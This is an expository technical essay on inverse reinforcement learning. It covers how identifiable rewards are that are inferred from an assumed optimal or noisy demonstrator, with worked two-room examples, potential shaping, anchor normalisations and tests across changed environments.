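# Testing the rewards that inverse reinforcement learning infers from an assumed optimal demonstrator

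## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what it would mean to test it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants, expressed as a reward function, from what it does. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with that function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers have used it for driving and robotics. Economists have a related method, dynamic discrete choice, which is about a decade older. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find nearly the same mathematics in each.

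To infer a reward from behaviour, an analyst has to assume something about how rewards produce behaviour, usually that the agent acts optimally, or optimally with some noise. This assumption is hard to check because nearly any behaviour is optimal for some reward. If the analyst is free to choose the reward after seeing the behaviour, they may never find an observation that contradicts it. Whether evidence can contradict an inferred reward depends on the analyst's other assumptions.

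### The forward problem and its inverse

The demonstrator is the person, animal or program whose behaviour the analyst observes. It moves through an environment, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, and a transition law that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A policy is the demonstrator's rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. A reward function R, which is not part of the environment, assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the demonstrator is assumed to pursue the discounted sum of these rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The environment, reward function and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice.

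A rat is at a fork in a maze. The left arm has one food pellet at its entrance, and the right arm has three pellets four steps further on. If each pellet is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.97, so the optimal policy is to go right.

The value of an action, Q(s, a), generalises that sum. It is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible ever after. The Bellman equation defines it in one line:

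Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E averages over next states according to the transition law.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem. The analyst has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The task, as quoted by Choi and Kim (2011) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, is to "determine the reward function that the agent is optimizing", which assumes that the agent is optimizing one.

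In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) turned this into a precise problem. In its simplest form, the analyst knows the environment and the demonstrator's whole policy, and looks for a reward function under which that policy is optimal. A candidate reward passes the test if, in every state, the demonstrator's action is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. The rewards that pass make up the feasible reward set, which is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among them, such as preferring a reward that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by a wide margin. The demonstrator's behaviour provides no evidence for that choice. Their formulation also uses one fixed environment instead of Russell's "variety of circumstances".

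### Three models of how rewards produce behaviour

The optimality assumption is a behavioural model, which is an assumed map from reward functions to policies (some authors call it the planner). In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that most current algorithms use one of three such models.

On the optimality assumption, the demonstrator only ever takes an action of highest value:

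π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max over a′ of Q(s, a′)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Unless actions tie exactly, this makes behaviour deterministic, and real data cause trouble at once. As Rawat and Rust point out, different people in the same recorded state typically make different choices, which a model with one best action per state cannot explain.

Boltzmann rationality makes better actions exponentially more likely:

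π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows its behaviour gets closer to optimal. With β = 1, the rat above goes right about 72% of the time. Only the present choice is treated as noisy, since Q is still calculated as if every later choice will be optimal.

Soft optimality, or maximum causal entropy, counts the later randomness too. The demonstrator maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus in each state, α times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choice there. The policy has the same shape with a different value inside it:

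π(a | s) = exp(Qₛ(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Qₛ(s, a′)/α)

Qₛ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ α log Σ exp(Qₛ(s′, a′)/α) ]

Skalse and Abate give the motivating example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections they could miss. A boundedly rational person might well avoid plans where small mistakes have serious consequences.

The reward inferred from the same behaviour can depend on which of the two noisy models the analyst assumes. Suppose one corridor leads to a room with one exit, another leads to a room with two, and all three exits give the same reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each corridor equally often. A soft-optimal demonstrator favours the room with two exits, by odds of nearly two to one when γ is close to 1, because having two equally good exits raises the room's soft value. An analyst who sees an even split would therefore infer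 equal rewards under the Boltzmann-rational model, but under the soft-optimal model would infer that each of the paired exits gives less reward than the single exit.

Researchers also disagree about what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust interpret the Boltzmann model as treating randomness as error in optimising, and soft optimality as treating it as a direct preference for mixing actions. Economists derive the soft-optimal formula from a third assumption, that the demonstrator optimises perfectly while taking into account factors the observer cannot see, which vary at random with a particular distribution. The same choice frequencies therefore fit both a demonstrator who likes to randomise and one who never errs. Because both noisy models give every action some probability, they can be contradicted only by frequencies over many choices, not by any single action.

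### The bundle of assumptions

Suppose the rat goes left every time. An analyst who assumes optimality and γ = 0.9 will conclude that three pellets are worth at most 1.52 times as much to this rat as one (perhaps it has just eaten). But three other explanations fit the record just as well. The rat may value every pellet at 1 and discount more steeply, since at γ = 0.7 the right arm is worth only 0.72. It may believe, after some bad experiences, that the right arm holds food two times in five, which lowers that arm's value to 0.79 at γ = 0.9. Or it may turn left out of habit, without comparing the arms.

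Every inferred reward depends on a behavioural model, the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment, and a discount factor. Analysts normally fix these three and solve for the reward. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs match the actual transition law. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and note that methods which never estimate a transition law still depend on it. Most methods also assume that the demonstrator sees the true state of the world. Choi and Kim consider this assumption often too strong, and they extended IRL to demonstrators who must infer the state from noisy observations. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, remark that researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, although none of the three standard behavioural models is robust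 to a wrong value.

Behaviour can also be used to infer a demonstrator's beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues (2025) took the reward as given, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred the servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes a method for inferring beliefs in a task where the demonstrator knows the structure but not the parameters, using simulated agents that catch fireflies in virtual reality. Both studies infer one factor behind behaviour by making assumptions about another. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) mentions no IRL method that infers an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone, and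 suggests that doing so would probably be computationally infeasible.

Inferring a reward also depends on assumptions that analysts seldom list. A forum proposal, *IRL in General Environments*, points out that typical algorithms don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions, or which other actions the person could have taken.

Suppose the analyst now commits to a definite reward, with three pellets worth 1.4, one pellet worth 1, and γ at 0.9. Shortening the right arm by one step raises its value from 0.92 to 1.02, so the rat should switch. If it keeps going left, at least one assumption is wrong, but the failure does not show which. The three pellets could be worth 1.3, γ could be 0.85, the rat may not have found out that the arm is shorter, or it may be running on habit. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, in which a failed prediction refutes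 a group of hypotheses together without identifying which to give up.

A stronger test is to lengthen both arms by ten steps. With a constant discount factor, both values shrink in the same proportion, so a rat that preferred the single pellet before must still prefer it. If it now goes right, no choice of pellet values or γ can reconcile the bundle of assumptions with its behaviour. Hyperbolic discounting allows this reversal because the discount per step is steep at first and flattens later, and Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature suggesting that people discount that way. Yet an analyst can still keep the bundle by attaching reward to the corridors as well as to the food, and supposing that the rat dislikes the lengthened left one. An assumption is testable if it rules out some observation that someone could make, so the bundle is testable here only if the analyst gives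 up the freedom to put reward anywhere.

### Four questions about an inferred reward

A reward is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the behaviour determines it uniquely, or up to a stated set of changes. Whether this holds is a mathematical question. Reward functions that yield the same policy in the observed environment are observationally equivalent, and there are always some if the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest reasons: a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and rescaling a reward changes no behaviour. Identifiability theorems take the behavioural model as given, so a proof that a model determines the reward is no evidence that any actual demonstrator fits the model. If none does, the analyst recovers a unique but wrong reward. This gap between the assumed model and how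 the demonstrator actually chooses is called misspecification.

No behaviour can refute the optimality assumption if a constant reward is allowed, because every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward. To test the assumption, the analyst has to restrict the candidate rewards in advance or compare optimality with a rival account. *Agents and Devices* (2018) adapts Bayesian IRL to estimate the probability that a trajectory comes from a system acting on some reward function, averaging over possible goals instead of naming one. The estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions about which goals are likely.

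An inferred reward may predict this demonstrator well even when the answers so far are discouraging. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues (2008) fitted a soft-optimal model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back. Predicting held-back trips in the same city is a weak test of the reward, though, because a record of what drivers usually do at each junction might also do well. The reason to infer a reward is that it should still apply when the environment changes. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change in the noise of the transitions is likely to make a copied policy unusable, while the reward carries over. For a given demonstrator, the claim that the reward carries over is empirical and could be false.

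A reward that predicts behaviour may still not be what the demonstrator wants. Suppose a woman takes the lift every morning because she wrongly thinks the stairs are locked. A reward for riding in lifts predicts her behaviour perfectly until somebody corrects her, but riding in lifts was never her aim. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the related problem that IRL assumes people act to optimise their reward directly, even when this is a poor way of communicating it. Asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it oneself at eight for several days so that a machine can learn. Perhaps a reward that predicted the woman's behaviour under every possible change, including corrected beliefs, would capture everything "wants" could mean, but real data cover very few changes. When behaviour cannot distinguish an unusual desire from an ordinary mistake,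 the analyst has to add a normative assumption about the reward or the planner, which no observation of behaviour can supply.

### Training a machine and predicting a system

How much of this matters depends on what the reward is for. Ng and Russell had two purposes in mind: finding the reward a natural system is optimising, and helping a machine acquire skilled behaviour.

When the goal is to train a machine, the reward only has to produce good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade one aim against another. The algorithm is designed to find a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, though they concede that it may never recover that reward. In the largest published application that Rawat and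 Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, with a reported improvement of 16 to 24% in global route quality. Here too, the routes can be better even if no traveller maximises that function.

Predicting what a particular system will do is a harder standard, because the reward has to describe that system accurately. Remonda and colleagues (2021) trained motor racing agents on a hand-written reward for fast lap times. The agents matched human speed, but with fundamentally different patterns of control. The reward worked well for teaching a machine to drive fast but was a poor guide to how the human drivers handled the car. Conversely, a reward that absorbs the demonstrator's mistakes may predict those mistakes accurately but teach a machine to repeat them.

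Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an inferred reward is correct. Theorems establish what perfect knowledge of a policy could reveal under a stated behavioural model, and how far the inferred reward can be off when that model is wrong. In experiments with artificial demonstrators, researchers can compare the inferred reward with the one they built in. Consistency tests on choice data check whether any reward in a restricted class could have produced a set of choices. Predictions about behaviour after a real change, such as a new price or a closed road, test the reward and the assumptions used to infer it together. Self-reports, brain recordings and interventions on the demonstrator add evidence other than behaviour, which may help identify whether the reward or one of the assumptions was wrong.

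## What optimal behaviour in one environment leaves undetermined

Suppose an analyst knows the environment, the discount factor and the demonstrator's entire policy, and correctly assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Observing more of the same behaviour would tell them nothing new about the reward. A lot about the reward would still be undetermined, and theorists have established how much.

A world with two rooms, A and B, can show most of what optimal behaviour leaves undetermined. In either room the demonstrator can stay or move, and both actions always succeed. Each step that starts in B gives a reward of 1 and each step that starts in A gives 0, whichever action the demonstrator takes. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, and moving there from A and then staying is worth 1. An optimal demonstrator therefore moves out of A and stays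 in B.

### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with rewards that depend only on the state. Call the demonstrator's action in each state a₁. The reward for being in a state is the same for every action there, so it cancels when the analyst compares actions, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a set of lecture slides. The policy is optimal if a₁ leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action a leads to:

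P₁V ≥ PₐV

P₁ and Pₐ are the matrices of transition probabilities for the two actions, V lists the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy, and the inequality has to hold in every state. V itself depends on the reward, because V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V and substituting gives a condition on R alone, with I for the identity matrix:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Let x be the reward in A and y the reward in B. If the demonstrator heads for B and stays there, the inequalities for both rooms reduce to y ≥ x. An analyst who knows the policy perfectly can therefore infer that B is no worse than A, but not how much better it is.

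The zero reward always meets the condition, because it makes the left side zero whatever the matrices contain, but under it every action is equally good. An obvious way to exclude it is to require the demonstrator's action to be strictly better than the alternatives.

The repair fails once the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. The analyst can then assign 1 to whatever the demonstrator did in each state and 0 to everything else. Following the policy earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ). Deviating once and then returning to the policy earns 0 now and 1 at every later step, for a return of γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 in every state. The calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so a reward built this way can make any deterministic policy strictly optimal in any environment.

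*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the same construction with any positive number in place of 1. However, the number has to be the same, or nearly the same, in every state. Suppose the demonstrator stays put in both rooms, and the analyst assigns 0.1 to staying in A and 10 to staying in B. Staying in A forever is then worth 0.2, while moving to B and staying there is worth 10, so the observed policy isn't optimal under this reward.

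The feasible reward set contains much more than these tricks. With a separate reward for each room and action, the policy of moving from A and staying in B is optimal whenever two inequalities hold:

R(A, move) + R(B, stay) ≥ 2R(A, stay)

3R(B, stay) − R(A, move) ≥ 2R(B, move)

The demonstrator's optimal behaviour places two constraints on the four rewards. Lowering the reward for leaving B from 1 to −1,000 violates neither. Watching a demonstrator who never leaves B therefore does not show whether leaving would be slightly worse than staying or far worse.

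### Potential shaping

Some of this freedom has a simple form. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward as follows:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added terms is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. For bounded potentials on an endless path, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The demonstrator can't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Cao and colleagues credit this result to Ng and colleagues (1999), who proved it for every Markov decision process.

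With a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B, the rewards become 0 for staying in A, 5 for moving from A to B, −4 for staying in B and −9 for moving from B to A. Staying in B forever is now worth −8. Leaving B is worth −8.5, because it gives a reward of −9 immediately and leads to A, where the best plan is worth 1. Moving out of A is still worth 1, compared with 0.5 for waiting there a step first. The optimal policy is therefore still to move from A to B and stay there.

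But the two rewards describe very different motives. Under the original one, the demonstrator likes being in B. Under the shaped one, every step spent in B has a negative reward, and the demonstrator stays because leaving has an even more negative one. Only the walk from A to B has a positive reward. An analyst asking whether the demonstrator likes room B will get opposite answers from two rewards that fit its behaviour equally well.

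Under strict optimality, the feasible set also includes rewards that shaping can't produce. For example, no choice of potentials turns the original reward into the one with −1,000 for leaving B and everything else unchanged. That reward is feasible because optimal behaviour shows only which action is best, so the analyst can lower the reward of any action the demonstrator never takes.

### What choice frequencies add

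A noisy demonstrator gives away more, because its choice frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another. Under soft optimality, with noise level α, the relation is exact:

α log[π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Qₛ(s, a) − Qₛ(s, b)

If the demonstrator in the two rooms is soft-optimal with α = 1 and the original reward, it moves from A about 62% of the time and stays in B about 62% of the time. In each room, the soft action value Qₛ is therefore 0.5 higher for the better action than for the other.

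The zero reward no longer fits, because under any constant reward this demonstrator would choose each option half the time in both rooms. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people cite the constant reward as though it made the problem hopeless under every model, even though soft optimality already rules it out as an explanation of most behaviour.

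The frequencies do not determine the level of the values in each state. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state, so the two-room world has two.

Econometricians found this limit first, in their work on dynamic discrete choice. According to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that two rewards produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping, given the same transition law and discount factor. So for soft-optimal demonstrators, shaping does account for the whole of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues put the result in a form that shows where the missing information is. For any function v of the state, the reward

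R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces the observed policy, and v is then the soft value of each state. An analyst who knew the values could calculate the reward, but the policy provides no information about them.

The frequencies don't determine the scale of the reward either. Multiplying every reward and α by ten doesn't change the behaviour. Analysts usually set α to 1 and measure rewards in units of noise.

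### A reward that fits any policy

If v is zero in that formula, the reward is α log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The case α = 1 shows that this works. Exponentiating the rewards in a state gives back the choice probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So every state has a soft value of zero, each action's value is its immediate reward, and the soft-optimal policy for this reward is the policy the analyst began with.

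An analyst can therefore infer a reward by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state and taking the logarithms of those frequencies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this log-probability reward, which van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) call a pseudo-reward in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when a standard form of IRL searches among rewards of this kind, it is equivalent to fitting a policy to the data by maximum likelihood. It is then a form of imitation, and the inferred reward adds no information to the record of what the demonstrator does.

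A perfect fit of this sort is no evidence that the demonstrator has a reward. A program with no goal could draw a random number in each room and head for B 62% of the time. Its log-probability reward would be identical to that of the soft-optimal demonstrator who likes B. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* includes the general version of this point, that every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. If the demonstrator doesn't choose soft-optimally, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the one it has.

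If the analyst may use any reward over states and actions, even frequencies over many choices can't contradict a noisy model. A possible exception is a demonstrator whose frequencies in A depend on how it got there, because a soft-optimal policy depends only on the present state. Even then, the analyst can add the recent past to the definition of the state and fit the model again.

### Limits on the reward that make refutation possible

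Behaviour can contradict the analyst's assumptions only if the analyst rules out some rewards in advance. Suppose the analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the room and that the two rooms have different rewards. If the demonstrator keeps alternating between A and B, moving from A is optimal only if B's reward is at least as high as A's, and moving from B is optimal only if A's is at least as high as B's. Both conditions hold only if the rewards are equal, which contradicts the assumptions. A demonstrator that always stays in its current room contradicts them too, so the assumptions rule out two of the four deterministic policies in this world.

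An analyst who allowed rewards for actions could have explained the alternating demonstrator by supposing that it likes to walk. This explanation is reasonable, since many people pace. The refutation is therefore meaningful only if the analyst had good grounds for excluding rewards for actions.

The same restriction has stronger consequences under soft optimality. A soft-optimal demonstrator with a room-only reward must head for B with the same probability from both rooms, because in either room the choice is between being in A and being in B at the next step. The 62% and 62% above meet this condition. If the demonstrator went to B 62% of the time from A and 80% of the time from B, no room-only reward would fit, at any noise level or discount factor. When the frequencies do match, an analyst can also use them to calculate the size of the reward. With the correct γ, the odds of 62 to 38 imply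 that B is worth 1 more than A per step, which is the true difference. Assuming γ = 0.9 would wrongly give 0.56.

Restricting rewards to depend only on the state can make them testable without identifying the right one. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. A demonstrator there picks actions uniformly at random whether its reward is constant or gives an extra 10 in a single state, because its actions don't affect where it goes. A preference for one action would therefore rule out every state-only reward, but uniform choices reveal nothing about which states the demonstrator likes.

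Kang's lecture note gives the general condition for state-only rewards. Behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant if only constant potentials produce shaping terms that depend on the state alone. The two rooms meet this condition because staying and moving lead to different rooms.

In machine learning, the best-known attempt to use it is adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning policy, and build its score from a reward part g and a potential part h:

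g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Training is meant to put the reward in g and everything else in h. Kang shows that when training succeeds perfectly and transitions are deterministic, the score equals log π(a | s), which the analyst could have estimated by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Recovering the reward from the score requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a well-connected environment that the data cover, and training that reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The architecture doesn't remove the need for a restriction, and an analyst who doesn't check the conditions may mistake an arbitrary split between g and h for a recovered reward.

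A deadline helps in another way. Kim and colleagues study soft-optimal demonstrators with a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. With deterministic transitions and a single starting state, the log-probability of each path equals its total reward plus a constant, so the path probabilities determine the total rewards up to that constant. Whether they also determine the reward of each separate action depends on how varied the possible paths are.

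The two-room demonstrator shows how a deadline can distinguish two rewards that are observationally equivalent over an endless future. On its last step in A, only the immediate reward matters. Under the original reward, staying and moving both earn 0, so it chooses each half the time. Under the shaped reward, moving earns 5, so it moves more than 99% of the time.

This works only if the analyst knows what the demonstrator's final position is worth to it. Cao and colleagues extend the result to any known final reward. If the final reward is unknown, it can offset the other rewards and leave the ambiguity in place. For example, a penalty of 10 for finishing in B, discounted to 5, cancels the reward of 5 for moving, so the last choice is 50:50 again.

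### Kalman's question about linear controllers

Control engineers reached the same problem much earlier. A linear controller pushes a system back towards its target in proportion to the system's deviation from it. In 1964 Kalman asked which such controllers are optimal for some quadratic cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and a quadratic cost is a weighted sum of the squared deviation and the squared push, added up over time.

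In a system with dx/dt = x + u, the deviation x grows on its own, like the tilt of a pole that has started to tip. A controller that applies u = −kx brings x back to zero for any gain k above 1.

Kalman's criterion uses a quantity called the return difference. Cut the feedback loop, feed in a steady wave, and subtract the wave that comes back round the loop from the one that went in. The return difference is the result as a multiple of the original wave. A stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. For this system it is

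1 + k/(iω − 1)

where ω is the frequency and i is the square root of −1. At ω = 0 its size is k − 1. A gain of 3 gives 2 there and stays above 1 at every other frequency. A gain of 1.5 gives 0.5 and fails.

So a controller with a gain of 1.5 steadies the pole, but no cost of the permitted form makes it optimal. Direct calculation gives the same result. A cost of qx² + u² makes gain k optimal only if q = k² − 2k. At k = 1.5, q would have to be −0.75, which would reward leaning. At k = 3, q must be 3. Kalman's restriction on the cost therefore provides a test of whether a controller is optimal for some permitted cost, and if it is, only one such cost fits.

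Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, then allowed the cost to include a cross term, the product of deviation and push. With it, every linear system whose controller reacts only to the present state is optimal for some quadratic cost. For the controller that failed, one such cost is

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x²

This expression is zero when the controller follows its own rule and positive otherwise. It is the continuous version of the reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator did. The same construction makes even a gain of 0.5 optimal, although that gain lets the pole fall over.

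For controllers without memory, adding a cross term to the cost therefore removes Kalman's test completely. Kreindler and Jameson also show that if the cost may include derivatives of the push, every sufficiently smooth linear controller with memory is optimal too. A cross term makes a push cost more in some positions than in others, which is true of many real machines. So an analyst who wants to claim that a controller is optimal needs some reason from outside the behaviour to leave the term out.

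### Anchor actions

Econometricians usually resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor, in each state. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement. Kang points out that the payoff of replacement is specified in the model rather than inferred from the data.

Kang's proof that an anchor determines everything else is also a recipe for calculating it. The log-ratio of choice probabilities gives the difference in value between each action and the anchor. If the anchor a₀ has reward 0 and α is 1, the soft value of each state satisfies

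V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s)

Every term except V comes from the data or the assumed discount factor γ, and because γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. The analyst can then use V to compute each action's value and subtract the discounted future value to get the action's reward.

Suppose an analyst of the two-room demonstrator assumes that doing nothing earns no reward, and so sets the reward for staying to 0 in both rooms. This is correct for A, but staying in B actually earns 1. With this wrong anchor, the recipe returns a reward of 1 for moving from A to B and −1 for moving back, so it misrepresents the demonstrator's preference for being in B as a preference for moving there.

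| | Reward 1 in B (true) | Potential of 10 in B | Log-probability | Staying anchored at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.97 | 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 5 | −0.47 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | −4 | −0.47 | 0 |
| B, move | 1 | −9 | −0.97 | −1 |

All four columns produce the same choice frequencies, so no amount of this demonstrator's behaviour will expose the mistake. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, and he is right in the sense that, for any policy, some reward with the chosen anchor fits it. But "normalisation" makes the assumption sound like a choice of units. Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless, whereas setting a separate zero in each room decides whether B is better than A, which may be what the analyst wanted to find out.

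*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor. Its method lets the analyst fix the average reward in each state under any reference mix of actions, where older methods needed one reference action that appears often in the data. The inferred reward is still unique, but it will still be wrong if the analyst fixes the wrong average. The average can also come from measurements, which is more useful because they add information that the choices don't contain. If a second dataset records outcomes for people in each state under the same policy, and those outcomes equal the reward on average, then the mean outcome in each state can be used as the average reward. In an experiment with 20 actions, adding such data recovered the reward better than anchor methods that used behaviour alone.

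### Questions that don't need the full reward

Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the equivalent set. If the transition law and discount factor are fixed, shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the differences in value between policies don't change. In every column of the table, for example, the value of going from A to B and staying there is exactly 1 higher than the value of remaining in A. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* concludes that an analyst who only wants to compare policies in the observed environment can use the log-probability reward and skip the anchor.

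Van der Laan and colleagues build a statistical theory on this, which gives valid confidence intervals for such comparisons when the policy is estimated with flexible machine-learning methods. They also cover the case where some of the demonstrator's actions are removed and it chooses again among the rest. The shaping ambiguity doesn't affect that prediction, because removing actions doesn't change where the remaining ones lead. The intervals account for limited data, but they assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that the discount factor is known.

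Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. This holds even when no reward in the class explains the expert, in which case the estimate converges on the best-fitting weights. They measure the error by how much it affects the fit, so a change in the weights that doesn't affect behaviour counts as no error. The rate therefore applies only to the part of the reward that behaviour determines.

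The columns of the table no longer match once the transition law or the discount factor changes. To predict what the demonstrator would do after such a change, an analyst has to know which column is right.

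## What observing the demonstrator in several environments settles

The four rewards in the table fit the two-room demonstrator equally well, but they lead to different predictions if the rooms change. Suppose the demonstrator acts by pressing one of two buttons, "stay" and "move", and an experimenter swaps where the buttons lead in room A. Pressing "stay" in A now takes the demonstrator to B, and pressing "move" leaves it in A. Nothing changes in B, and each button in each room gives the same reward as before.

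Take a strictly optimal demonstrator with γ = 0.5. Under the original reward, staying in B forever is still worth 2, so the two buttons in A are worth

stay: 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

move: 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

and the demonstrator presses "stay". Under the shaped reward, pressing "move" in A gives 5 and leaves the demonstrator where it can press again, so pressing it forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10. Room B is now a place to leave. Going back to A is worth −9 + 0.5 × 10 = −4, and staying in B forever is worth −8. The buttons in A are therefore worth

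stay: 0 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2

move: 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10

and the demonstrator presses "move". A single press in A rules out one of the two rewards.

A soft-optimal demonstrator (α = 1) separates all four columns, although the analyst needs frequencies over many presses:

| | Reward 1 in B (true) | Potential of 10 in B | Log-probability | Staying anchored at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewiring, "move" in A | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
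| After rewiring, "move" in A | 38% | over 99% | 62% | 84% |
| Before rewiring, "stay" in B | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| After rewiring, "stay" in B | 62% | 13% | 62% | 59% |

An analyst who uses the log-probability reward to predict behaviour in a new environment is just copying the old policy. Under this reward, every room has a soft value of zero however the buttons are rewired, so the analyst will always predict that the demonstrator goes on pressing them exactly as before. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic in this way.

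The calculation also assumes that the reward depends on which button is pressed, not on what the button does. Suppose instead that the shaped reward of 5 is for walking from A to B. After the rewiring, pressing "stay" gives that reward, and the shaped reward again predicts the same behaviour as the original. Shaping of this kind leaves the optimal policy unchanged under every transition law, so no rewiring can reveal it, but a different discount factor can. With the original wiring and γ = 0.9, an optimal demonstrator still goes to B under the true reward but stays in A under the shaped reward, because any trip to B then loses more reward than it gains.

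### Ambiguity that experiments remove

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh ask how far this strategy can go when the demonstrator is strictly optimal and its reward depends only on the state. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. They prove that non-constant rewards are equivalent only when one is a rescaled copy of the other, possibly with a constant added. They regard this ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Observing the demonstrator in a suitable new environment can remove any other ambiguity.

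One of their examples is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a location x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y, which lies on one of the shortest routes. When the walls are moved, the agent's behavior shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which constrains the relative size of the two rewards.

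An experimenter who could set any transition law would need few environments. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between staying forever in one state or another, and find the best and worst states by elimination. For each other state, they then offer a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. One environment can include such a choice in every state at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

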